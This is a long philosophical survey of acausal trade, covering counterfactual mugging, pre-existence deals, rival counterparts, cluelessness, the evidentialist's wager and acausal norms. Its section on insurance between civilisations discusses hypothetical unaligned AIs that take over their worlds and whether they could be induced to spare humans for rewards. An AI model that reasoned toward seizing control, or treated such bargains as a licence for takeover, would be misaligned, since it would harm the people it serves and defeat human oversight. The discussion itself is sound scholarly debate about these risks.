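In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong accepts that an agent should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if it considers the problem before the coin toss, because it can then expect to profit. Similarly, a causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem would change how she decides before the predictor examined her, because she would end up richer. But an agent that first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin lands tails can't expect to gain by paying, so Armstrong thinks it should keep its money.

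Armstrong gives a version in which the result depends on a multiplication instead of a coin. For a moment you may not know whether 17 × 19 is 323, and you could commit to paying either way. Armstrong thinks it would clearly be better to check the answer. If an agent had to honour every deal it would have accepted when it knew less, it would have to disregard even facts it could work out in its head.

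An agent can commit early to deals about future coin tosses, but it cannot commit to anything before it exists. Suppose a predictor tells you there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different values, which you consider stupid, would have been born in your place. Armstrong thinks you gain nothing by serving those values now. A deal to do so, which he treats as insurance against never existing, might have been worth accepting beforehand, but nobody existed to accept it, and from the moment you exist, you can only lose by it.

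Armstrong adds that an agent that refuses these bargains would never want to change its mind, unlike a causal decision theorist before Newcomb's problem, who expects to gain by changing how she decides. This makes refusal stable, but it doesn't show that refusal is correct. An agent built to honour pre-existence deals might be equally content to stay as it is, because it would judge any change by the same prior probabilities. Armstrong's argument shows that an agent that starts out caring only about gains from its present position has no reason to become one that honours such deals.

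### Whether the agent needs to have committed

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, doesn't think that paying depends on an earlier commitment. His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the person will pay him once they reach a cash machine. Soares says he would pay because, when he stands at the machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. If this is the right way to compare options, the lack of an earlier chance to commit is no objection to paying.

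*operationalizing fdt*, an attempt to make functional decision theory precise, finds that an agent will pay the driver without a commitment only if its calculation leaves out facts that depend on its decision, such as its rescue. T's existence depended on a coin toss and not on how T would decide, so T's calculation would have to leave out more than these facts for T to judge the deal as the souls did.

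DiGiovanni objects to asking T to do that. He intrinsically cares only about the real world, and says the usual reason for acting as if he cared about unreal ones is that a rational agent's choices should be consistent over time, a requirement he sees no independent reason to accept. Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, finds this position puzzling. He asks why, if you care only about the one real world, you would ever want to bind your later self, who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answers that your later self has different incentives. Before the rescue, you benefit if the driver predicts that you will pay, but at the cash machine you would be better off keeping your money. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he still thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows.

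### Simulations, networks and real possible worlds

Armstrong allows three exceptions to his argument. In each of them, honouring the deal can benefit an agent that exists.

T might be a simulation that someone is running to settle the deal before the real agents exist. In the coin-toss example, suppose each agent would give one unit and lose 0.5 by doing so. If T is the simulation, agreeing means that S will give a unit if S comes to exist, which is worth 0.5 on average. If T is the real agent, it loses 0.5 by agreeing and gains nothing. An agent that reasons causally should therefore agree if it thinks it is more likely to be the simulation, as long as it cares about the world outside the simulation. Armstrong previously argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way. He now thinks that argument was wrong, since only an agent that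 might be the simulation has this reason to agree.

A large network of existing agents might reward those who honour pre-existence deals and punish those who don't. T would then have a reason to give if it expected the network's response to be worth more than the 0.5 it would lose by giving. That reason depends on what existing agents will do, not on S's lost chance of existing. A network could enforce almost any other rule in the same way, so its power to make T comply is no evidence that T owed S anything.

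The third exception is modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as our own. On this view, S exists in its own world, and T may care what happens there. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical difference between another possible world and a causally disconnected part of this one. As in any acausal trade, T must care about S's world and have a reason to think their choices are linked.

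### Insurance between civilisations

The disagreement came up again in a discussion of AI takeover. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed that, if humanity keeps control of its future, it should use some of its resources to reward AIs that take over their worlds but spare the people in them. An AI that took over our world might then leave Earth alone in the hope of a reward from humans who kept control of theirs.

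Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the post, extended this to insurance between civilisations. He imagines three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover that kills its inhabitants. If the planets that avoid takeover use some of their resources to save the others, everyone survives unless all three fail. Each planet's risk falls from 50% to 12.5%, so all of them would want the deal beforehand.

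Soares objected that the more competent planets could think a little longer and discover that they were safe. He said nobody lets a lifelong smoker with an enormous tumour join a pool for cancer insurance. The smoker can argue that the others would have accepted him before anyone knew who was ill, but they can reply that they don't smoke. Greenblatt answered that this is counterfactual mugging again. He said that if each planet could find out, just by thinking, whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, all of them would prefer to make the deal before finding out. He compared this to buying life insurance while young, and to a mugging that depends on the twentieth digit of pi, which the player could look up.

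Soares sees such an offer as a reward for making a decision without using a certain fact. On this view, accepting makes sense if the reward is worth more than using the fact. You lose little by ignoring a digit of pi, but you may lose a lot by ignoring how competent you are, because you would also have to ignore your ability to find better deals. One such deal could insure a capable civilisation against a small group of its own rebels launching an AI too early. The civilisation would know much more about what that AI would want than about what distant strangers' AIs would want. Soares therefore compared Greenblatt's deal to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print.

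James Faville replied that the traders would be the successors of humans and their alien equivalents, probably AIs that shared their goals. How competent a civilisation was before it built such an AI needn't have much to do with how the AI reasons, so ignoring that competence might be more like ignoring a digit of pi. Faville suggested that these AIs could take account of a civilisation's physical history while ignoring some of the logical facts that would reveal whether that history led to success.

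The pool also fails if its members all suffer the same disaster. If Greenblatt's three planets always succeed or fail together, each planet's risk remains 50%. Soares thought this a serious possibility, since controlling advanced AI might simply be too hard for any civilisation like ours. Greenblatt expected that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of similar civilisations would keep control. In Soares's summary of the argument, one civilisation in a thousand survives, each survivor gives a millionth of its resources to the pool, and overhead and competing offers reduce the amount by another factor of a thousand. This would leave a trillionth of a universe's resources for each rescue. Greenblatt thought that could be enough, because sparing people would take only a tiny share of the AI's vast resources.

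Even a civilisation that wants insurance now may not pay once it is safe. Matolcsi wanted to commit in advance because he worried that his future self, once safe, would find reasons not to pay. Dai doubted that people today can bind their successors, and compared such a commitment to a child's vow to spend all their adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend one part in a hundred million of their wealth on toys. But Dai pointed out that such a small share matters little to people today partly because extra money brings them less and less benefit. It could matter more to successors who valued every additional unit of resources equally.

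Greenblatt and Soares disagreed less by the end of their discussion than at the start. Both thought that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people after a takeover. Greenblatt's wild guess was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and a 20% chance on Soares's, assuming that kindness had not already achieved most of what insurance could.

### Attitudes to risk

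Soares also argued that if humanity is 75 fair coin tosses away from success, humans survive in only about one in 4 × 10²² branches of the quantum multiverse, and even all the survivors' resources together couldn't buy one star for each branch that failed. Faville argued that this figure matters only to traders who use everything they know. A trader that used a less informed estimate, such as a 15% chance that humanity would succeed, might find a deal worthwhile even with successors who turned out never to exist.

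However, he thought that a buyer of insurance would have a special reason to be stricter. Suppose a civilisation has a 50% chance of disaster and needs one unit of resources for its rescue. It can choose between two possible insurers:

| Insurer | Average payment after a disaster | Civilisation's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to exist, pays 1 unit | 1 unit | 100% |
| Has a 10% chance of existing, pays 20 units | 2 units | 55% |

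An agent that only wants more resources should choose the insurer that is unlikely to exist, because it provides twice as much on average. A civilisation that wants to survive should choose the one that is certain to exist, because the other can't help if it doesn't exist. The civilisation therefore cares which counterparts turn out to exist, as well as how much they would provide on average.

The same difference gives other agents a reason to offer insurance. A civilisation that badly wants to avoid disaster may offer generous terms, such as 20 units if it survives in return for one if it doesn't. An agent that values each unit equally might accept even if the civilisation's successors had only a 10% chance of existing, since it would receive about two units on average for each one it gave up. The deal would usually leave the agent worse off, and it would have to give up its unit after learning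 that the successors never existed. An agent that followed Armstrong's advice would refuse at that point, so a civilisation that could predict this would look for another insurer.

Faville also mentions that a cautious civilisation could use unlikely counterparts to make risky trades that increase its resources on average, then spend the gains on guarantees from counterparts that are more likely to exist.

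## Can the estimates be good enough to act on?

In the examples so far, T could put the chance that S exists at 10% or 60%. Critics of acausal trade doubt that a real agent could estimate such chances well enough to justify giving something up.

### Rival counterparts

Most examples of acausal trade describe two agents that predict each other. Critics call this misleading because neither agent has a description of the other. There are more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, so even a superintelligence couldn't work out what each of them would decide. T has to pick S out of all these possible agents before it can consider a trade.

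Suppose T imagines a civilisation that would support T's favourite charity if T left an apple in a certain place. One critic guesses that such civilisations make up at most one in 10¹⁰⁰ of all possible civilisations. Others might care just as much about keeping the place empty, and would do harm if T left an apple there. T doesn't know which kind is more common, and finding out could take more resources than T would gain from the trade.

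A low probability by itself only makes the gift smaller. In Armstrong's model, T should give a little however unlikely S is. Rival counterparts are a bigger problem because they could make the gift harmful on balance.

Pascal's wager faces the same difficulty. Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet, since an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small the chance of getting it. The many-gods objection is that other possible gods might punish that belief, and the wager gives no reason to favour one god over the rest. Someone who urges T to satisfy a particular counterpart likewise has to explain why T should ignore the others.

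Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, works with finite rewards. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay double tomorrow. Pascal doubts that he will. The mugger replies that if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance he is honest, handing over the wallet for a 2,000-fold repayment is a good bet. However low a probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. He finally gets the wallet by promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

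One remedy is to cap utility. If nothing could be worth more to T than a million times what it gives up, then a chance below one in a million would never justify the gift. Another remedy is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. Robin Hanson suggested doubting any claim that you can affect vast numbers of people who can't affect you in the same way. Yudkowsky objected that this would mean rejecting such a claim even when the evidence for it was overwhelming. Hanson's remedy gives less reason to doubt evidential cooperation, because the relation between agents there is symmetric.

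### When the sign is unknown

Suppose T loses 1 unit by leaving the apple. Agents of type A would respond by doing something worth 10 million units to T. Agents of type B are equally powerful and would respond by doing T 10 million units of harm. T thinks the chance that type A exists and would respond to its choice is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and it thinks the same about type B. The expected reward is then between 1 and 100 units, and so is the expected harm.

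| T's estimate | Chance of A, per million | Chance of B, per million | Expected result of leaving the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat likelier | 3 | 2 | +9 |
| B is somewhat likelier | 2 | 3 | −11 |
| Both are equally likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Most favourable | 10 | 0.1 | +98 |
| Least favourable | 0.1 | 10 | −100 |

If T uses a single best guess, it can always reach a decision. With the guess in the first row, T should leave the apple, but that decision depends on a difference of one in a million between two figures for which T has almost no evidence. If T keeps the whole range, it can conclude only that the act is worth between −100 and +98 units.

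This is different from a tie. If leaving the apple and not leaving it were exactly equal in value, halving the cost of the apple would make leaving it the better choice. Here, halving the cost only shifts the range to −99.5 to +98.5, so T still can't tell whether leaving the apple is good or bad.

To know that it should leave the apple, T needs a reason to expect more beneficiaries than objectors, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. Suppose it had good reason to think that type A is three times as likely as type B, but didn't know how likely either was. The chance of B would then lie between 0.1 and about 3.3 in a million, and leaving the apple would be worth between 1 and about 66 units. T would know that it should act, even though its highest estimate of the benefit was more than sixty times its lowest.

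### Cluelessness and unawareness

Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when you can't tell which of two acts would have better consequences overall. In simple cases you have no evidence either way, so the unknown effects may seem to cancel out, but in complex cases you have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. T's case is complex if T has some reason to think evolved agents would welcome an act and some reason to think others would object.

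*Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves's account of the orthodox Bayesian answer, in which each person settles on definite probabilities by whatever means and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Two people with the same evidence may then reach different verdicts. This is awkward for trade because S has to predict what T will do, and S has no way to reproduce T's best guess if it was arbitrary.

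*Should you go with your best guess?* argues that beliefs should sometimes be indeterminate. An act may then be neither good, bad, nor exactly neutral in expectation. A common model of such beliefs uses a set of probabilities instead of one. Under a decision rule called maximality, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. Leaving the apple and not leaving it are then both permissible for T. Under a more cautious rule that compares the worst cases, T should keep its unit.

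Some philosophers reply that ranges are as arbitrary as single numbers. T chose 1 in 10 million as its lower limit but had no better reason for that figure than for 1 in 20 million. They think unclear evidence may justify being unsure which probability to adopt, but not holding a belief without a definite probability.

Even a range assumes that T has listed the relevant types. Other agents may want things that T has never thought of. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) builds a general argument on this problem, which he calls unawareness:

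1. To prefer one act to another because of its total consequences, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all of them, would judge it better.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you can't say how that idealised self would compare the two acts.
3. Our understanding of consequences across the cosmos is that coarse, because many of them have never occurred to us in any detail.

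DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer one act over another. The argument extends to any values with a wide enough scope, so it is a problem for acausal traders, who have to care about places they can't reach. He does not conclude that nothing matters, since an agent can still be guided by honesty, compassion or other values that don't depend on total consequences.

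One objection is that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out, since we don't know which are larger. DiGiovanni answers that learning of a new possibility should change what we expect of those we haven't thought of. For example, if T discovers that some agents would object to the apple, it might suspect that there are more objectors it hasn't thought of, but also that it has overlooked an equally large group of supporters. He thinks it is unclear how such suspicions add up, which is different from knowing that they balance.

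Another objection, from the comments on his post, is that cluelessness can't make any other act look better than the one that seemed best before, so we may as well do that one. Other commenters reply that if the argument for cluelessness is correct, we no longer have the reasons that made that act seem best.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that someone who cares about consequences can have reasons to prefer an act even when no act is better across the whole range, especially once practical considerations count. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* holds that we can reach the idealised self's verdict without adding up the consequences. DiGiovanni had already discussed principles of deferring to a better-informed self, and objected that they don't establish which act has the better expected consequences.

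If either reply works, T may be justified in choosing without a reliable estimate. T would still need a reason to think that S's choice is correlated with its own, and the practical considerations that decide T's choice may differ from those that decide S's.

### Discounts, groups and large numbers

Defenders of acausal trade point out that all trade involves uncertainty. A merchant who thinks a buyer has a 10% chance of defaulting can still ship the goods if the price is high enough. By the same reasoning, a weak signal about S may justify a small gift. Some defenders accept that this reasoning also applies to prayer, which may be worth trying if it takes little effort and has some chance of bringing a large benefit.

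This is a reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't address rival counterparts. The merchant knows roughly how often buyers pay, and has no reason to fear that an unseen stranger will punish her for shipping the goods. T can discount a benefit for uncertainty only if it knows that no harm outweighs the benefit.

A better reply is that groups can be easier to estimate than individuals. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down this year, but can estimate how many. Similarly, T may know nothing about any particular agent and still expect evolved agents to dislike injury much more often than they like it. This kind of comparison determines whether an act does more good than harm. But the insurer has records of many fires, while T has evidence from only one planet, so the reply works best for preferences that evolution or social life would tend to produce almost anywhere.

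But the groups whose values we can predict may not be suitable trading partners. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that the link between two agents' decisions is more complex and fragile than most people who discuss it assume. If so, the agents whose choices are correlated with yours either roughly share your values, which leaves little to trade, or have values you can hardly predict. The writer drafted the post in 2023 and later published it with a warning that he disagreed with parts of it. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, at least for humans and early AI systems. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that agents' choices correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't.

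Some agents may have values that differ from T's in ways T can predict. For example, biologists distinguish species that have many young and invest little in each from species that have few and invest a lot. T might be able to guess how the values of intelligent agents descended from the first kind would differ from its own. But this is only useful if those agents still make decisions in a way similar enough to T's.

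Armstrong concluded that most obstacles to acausal trade are practical, and that the number of potential agents could be so high that a lot of trade happens anyway. He also warned that an agent can only guess what its counterparts are like, so its biases affect every guess.

Large numbers can compensate for small probabilities, but they don't show whether an act helps or hurts overall. Suppose types A and B had a million times as many opportunities to respond to T's apple, each with the same chances as before. The range would then run from about −99 million to +99 million units. The larger population would give T a strong reason to leave the apple if T knew that beneficiaries outnumbered objectors, but otherwise T would just have much more at stake.

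### The evidentialist's wager

T may also doubt the decision theory behind acausal trade. In the discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, one participant says that every formal decision theory has clear and serious flaws, so nobody can confidently derive acausal trade from one. Another replies that you don't have to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong, and that several plausible theories seem to support trade. The first participant answers that people are bad at listing all the plausible theories. For example, nobody in the first half-century of decision theory thought updateless choice might be worth investigating.

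*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist can act without settling this dispute. It uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is again right 99% of the time. One box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other holds either ten doses or none.

1. On the evidential view, you can expect to save 9.9 lives by taking one box and 1.1 by taking both. Taking one is better by 8.8 lives.
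2. On the causal view, taking both boxes saves one more life, whatever the predictor did.
3. Suppose you give the evidential view a probability of 1% and the causal view 99%. If you weight the stakes accordingly, one box is ahead by 0.088 lives on the first view and behind by 0.99 on the second, so you should take both.
4. Now suppose many other agents face the same problem, and your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. Each agent adds another 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes but nothing to the causal ones.
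5. With 1,025 such agents, the evidential stakes reach 99 lives and the two sides balance. With more, you should take one box.

Estimates of how many people could live in the future reach 10¹⁶ or more, so MacAskill and colleagues consider about a thousand a conservative figure. They conclude that altruists should generally follow evidential decision theory even if they think causal decision theory is much more likely to be correct.

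In the example of time and space, giving costs T half a unit on either view. On the evidential view, each S that certainly exists and always matches T's choice adds 5 units. If T assigns that view a probability of 1%, it should give when there are more than ten such counterparts. At 20%, one counterpart is enough.

The argument assumes that you should weigh theories by what is at stake under each. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case where your choice could save a million lives under one theory but could only gain you a stick of gum under the other. Intuitively, the lives should decide your choice. They also imagine a book that would tell you for $5 which theory is correct. If you ought simply to follow the true theory, you have no reason to buy the book, since under either theory the best option is to act without spending the $5. Yet it would seem reckless not to buy it when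 lives are at stake.

They acknowledge that this way of hedging has unsolved problems. If you are uncertain about decision theories, you may also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Or you might believe you should follow whichever theory you find most likely instead of hedging.

Other agents can also lower the evidential stakes. In another example from the same paper, you can take $10,000 for charity in one box, and a second box may hold $20,000. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do and gives everything to a cause that undoes your charity's work. On the evidential view, taking only the second box is better by $9,600 if we ignore the twin, but by $4,800 if we include him. The causal stakes are $10,000 either way. With a great many evil twins, evidential decision theory would strongly favour taking both boxes.

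MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if the effects of good and evil twins balanced exactly, so the evidential stakes must be high in one direction or the other. A critic objects that this doesn't help an agent who can't tell which direction. The agent's choice would give it no evidence of a good or bad overall effect, so it would be in the same position as T with the apple.

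One answer is that you know of at least one agent with both your values and your way of deciding, which is you. Values and decision methods may also be correlated, in which case agents who decide as you do tend to want what you want. These points support the wager but not trade, because they give you a reason to serve your own values rather than another agent's.

High stakes can make even someone who mostly rejects acausal reasoning unsure whether an act is good. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives the example of an agent who thinks there is a 10% chance that acausal influence is real. An act is worth 10²⁰ units if it isn't real, and anything from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹ if it is. The act's expected value is therefore between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. The benefit of 10²⁰ is negligible compared with that range, so the agent no longer knows whether the act is good overall.

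CLR doubts that large numbers create a similar wager for trade, because each value system added to a compromise leaves less attention for the rest. The gains from trade come from shared priorities and from agents doing what they are best placed to do. Oesterheld adds in a note that a wager still applies when choosing between views about which agents are linked to you. If one view implies ten linked agents who share your values and none who don't, while another implies a million who do and 200,000 who don't, you should mostly act on the second because much more is at stake.

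### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, adding up the consequences may not show which choice is better. Infinitely many copies of you would face the choice about the cure. Each would save ten lives if they all took one box and one life if they all took both. The total is infinite in both cases, and in standard arithmetic the two infinities are the same size, so evidential decision theory seems indifferent between them. Critics have therefore suggested that evidential cooperation needs a finite universe large enough to hold many linked agents.

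Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a way round this in 1997. Their rule compares worlds within larger and larger regions around you. If one world contains more value than another in every region beyond a certain size, it is better. By this rule, ten lives per copy is better than one. Frank Arntzenius later adapted the rule to compare acts by the expected value in each region.

Under Arntzenius's rule, the evidential stakes rise without limit as the region grows, while the causal stakes stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues point out that taking one box is then the right choice for anyone who gives evidential decision theory any probability above zero.

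However, the verdict depends on where the agents are. Suppose each region of a certain size contains three agents who would each benefit T and two who would each harm it by the same amount. As T counts agents further away, the total benefit continues to exceed the total harm. But there are infinitely many agents of both kinds, so we could rearrange them so that each region has two who would harm T for every one who would benefit it. The total harm would then exceed the total benefit, even though we had only moved the agents.

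This conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which two worlds are equally good if they contain the same individuals and everyone is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that this principle, together with some other very plausible assumptions, implies that many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports their wager.

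Treutlein's condition for a beneficial compromise uses each type's share of the other agents, which can be finite even when the total number of agents is infinite. If agents of each type are spread evenly through space, T can compare their shares in ever larger regions. But this method also depends on counting agents in an order that starts from T's location, and S would start from somewhere else.

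### Waiting

An agent that can't estimate these things now might do better later. For example, T might be able to study types A and B before it decides about the apple, and think it equally likely to end up in the most or the least favourable row of the table. If it then leaves the apple only in the favourable case, it can expect 49 units, minus the value of whatever the study uses up. Leaving the apple without the study would be worth −1 on average. The even odds are another best guess, but any real chance of learning whether leaving the apple has positive or negative value gives T a reason to wait if it can still leave the apple later.

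Waiting has drawbacks too. If T waits because it is uncertain, agents that reason as T does will probably wait as well, so nobody benefits in the meantime. The information may never arrive, since T can't observe causally disconnected regions. Learning more can also break the link between T's choice and S's, as the postal worker's news does in Oesterheld's example. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, T can't justify either waiting or giving by its total consequences.

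Waiting at most preserves the chance to trade. It isn't itself a trade, because neither agent does anything for the other. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* suggests that one way to preserve that chance is to make any advanced AI systems people build cooperative towards other value systems. It argues that this would plausibly benefit many agents, even if we can't tell exactly who they are or what each wants.

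### Cooperation heuristics

CLR suggests that humans should follow simple rules, which it calls cooperation heuristics, instead of trying to calculate an ideal compromise. An example is to help other cooperators' value systems when you can do a lot for them at little cost, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. The post also outlines a more demanding procedure:

- Consider only value systems found on Earth, and weight them by how many of their supporters take this kind of cooperation seriously and how much influence those people have.
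- Reduce the effect of historical accidents on the weights, perhaps by using surveys of people's moral intuitions.
- Find out what would help each value system most, for example by asking its supporters.
- Change or drop projects that would harm other value systems.
- Use a random method to decide which unfamiliar values to study, giving common ones a higher chance.
- Concentrate on the work you are better placed to do than other cooperators are.

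If the art lover in Oesterheld's example lived on Earth, she could avoid much of the guesswork about aliens by asking the people around her how best to relieve suffering. Those people needn't be her trading partners, and their choices needn't be linked to hers.

The procedure still requires judgement at almost every step. CLR hopes that if people honestly look for an impartial rule, their mistakes will be as likely to favour a value system as to harm it. It also warns that a random choice produces no gains if people ignore unwelcome results. CLR ends the post by doubting that the idea has strong practical implications.

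To test whether following such a rule is trade, we can ask whether the agent would act differently if it thought no distant agent's choice was linked to its own. If T would give 3 units out of kindness but gives 5 because of what it expects from S, only the extra 2 are trade. CLR says the simple rule about giving help that takes little effort makes sense even for people who reject acausal reasoning, since there are many ordinary reasons to cooperate.

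### Widely acceptable norms

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that agreement about norms matters more than trade with particular counterparts. He imagines a society of civilisations that can't communicate but can all think about which rules such a society would accept. He believes moral philosophers have long been doing something like this.

The reasoning sounds circular, because whether a civilisation supports a norm depends on whether others do. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, a result in logic related to Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement that every civilisation keeps a certain norm. Suppose each civilisation keeps it if it can prove "if X is provable, then X is true". The argument then runs as follows:

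1. If X is provable, the weaker statement "if X is provable, then X is true" is provable as well.
2. Every civilisation keeps the norm when that weaker statement is provable. So if X is provable, X is true.
3. The civilisations can prove step 2 from the way they all work. That gives them the proof they were looking for, so they all keep the norm.

The lemma shows that the circular dependence can be resolved, but it doesn't determine which norm the civilisations would keep, because the same proof works for any rule they treat in this way, even a pointless one. The proof also assumes that they are disposed to keep the norm under the same condition and can prove this about each other. T would have to estimate how many real civilisations fit that description.

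Critch looks for a norm that others would also choose, based on something fundamental to living and thinking beings. He suggests respect for boundaries, by which he means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side. Cells have membranes, people have skin and homes, and countries have borders. He thinks a rule against entering someone's home without permission is more likely to be widely accepted than a rule about following each season's fashions. Under the same norm, other civilisations should get our consent before they visit Earth or fill our surroundings with copies of themselves.

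Such broad norms are less exposed to rival counterparts than the apple is, because many different agents have boundaries to protect. But an agent that wants to change as much of the universe as possible might prefer a norm that lets it ignore others' boundaries. Critch doesn't claim to have fully argued that respect for boundaries would be accepted everywhere. He also doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms, and points out that humans often treat each other badly.

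Keeping a norm can be part of a trade if the agent has to sacrifice something to keep it and does so because it expects others to do the same. T and S make such a trade when they both hold back from their opposed projects for green objects. A civilisation that respects boundaries only because it thinks this is right would do so even if it were alone in the universe, so it isn't trading. Critch leaves open whether civilisations would keep these norms because they value them in themselves or as a means to something else, and suggests that over time either motive can turn into the other.
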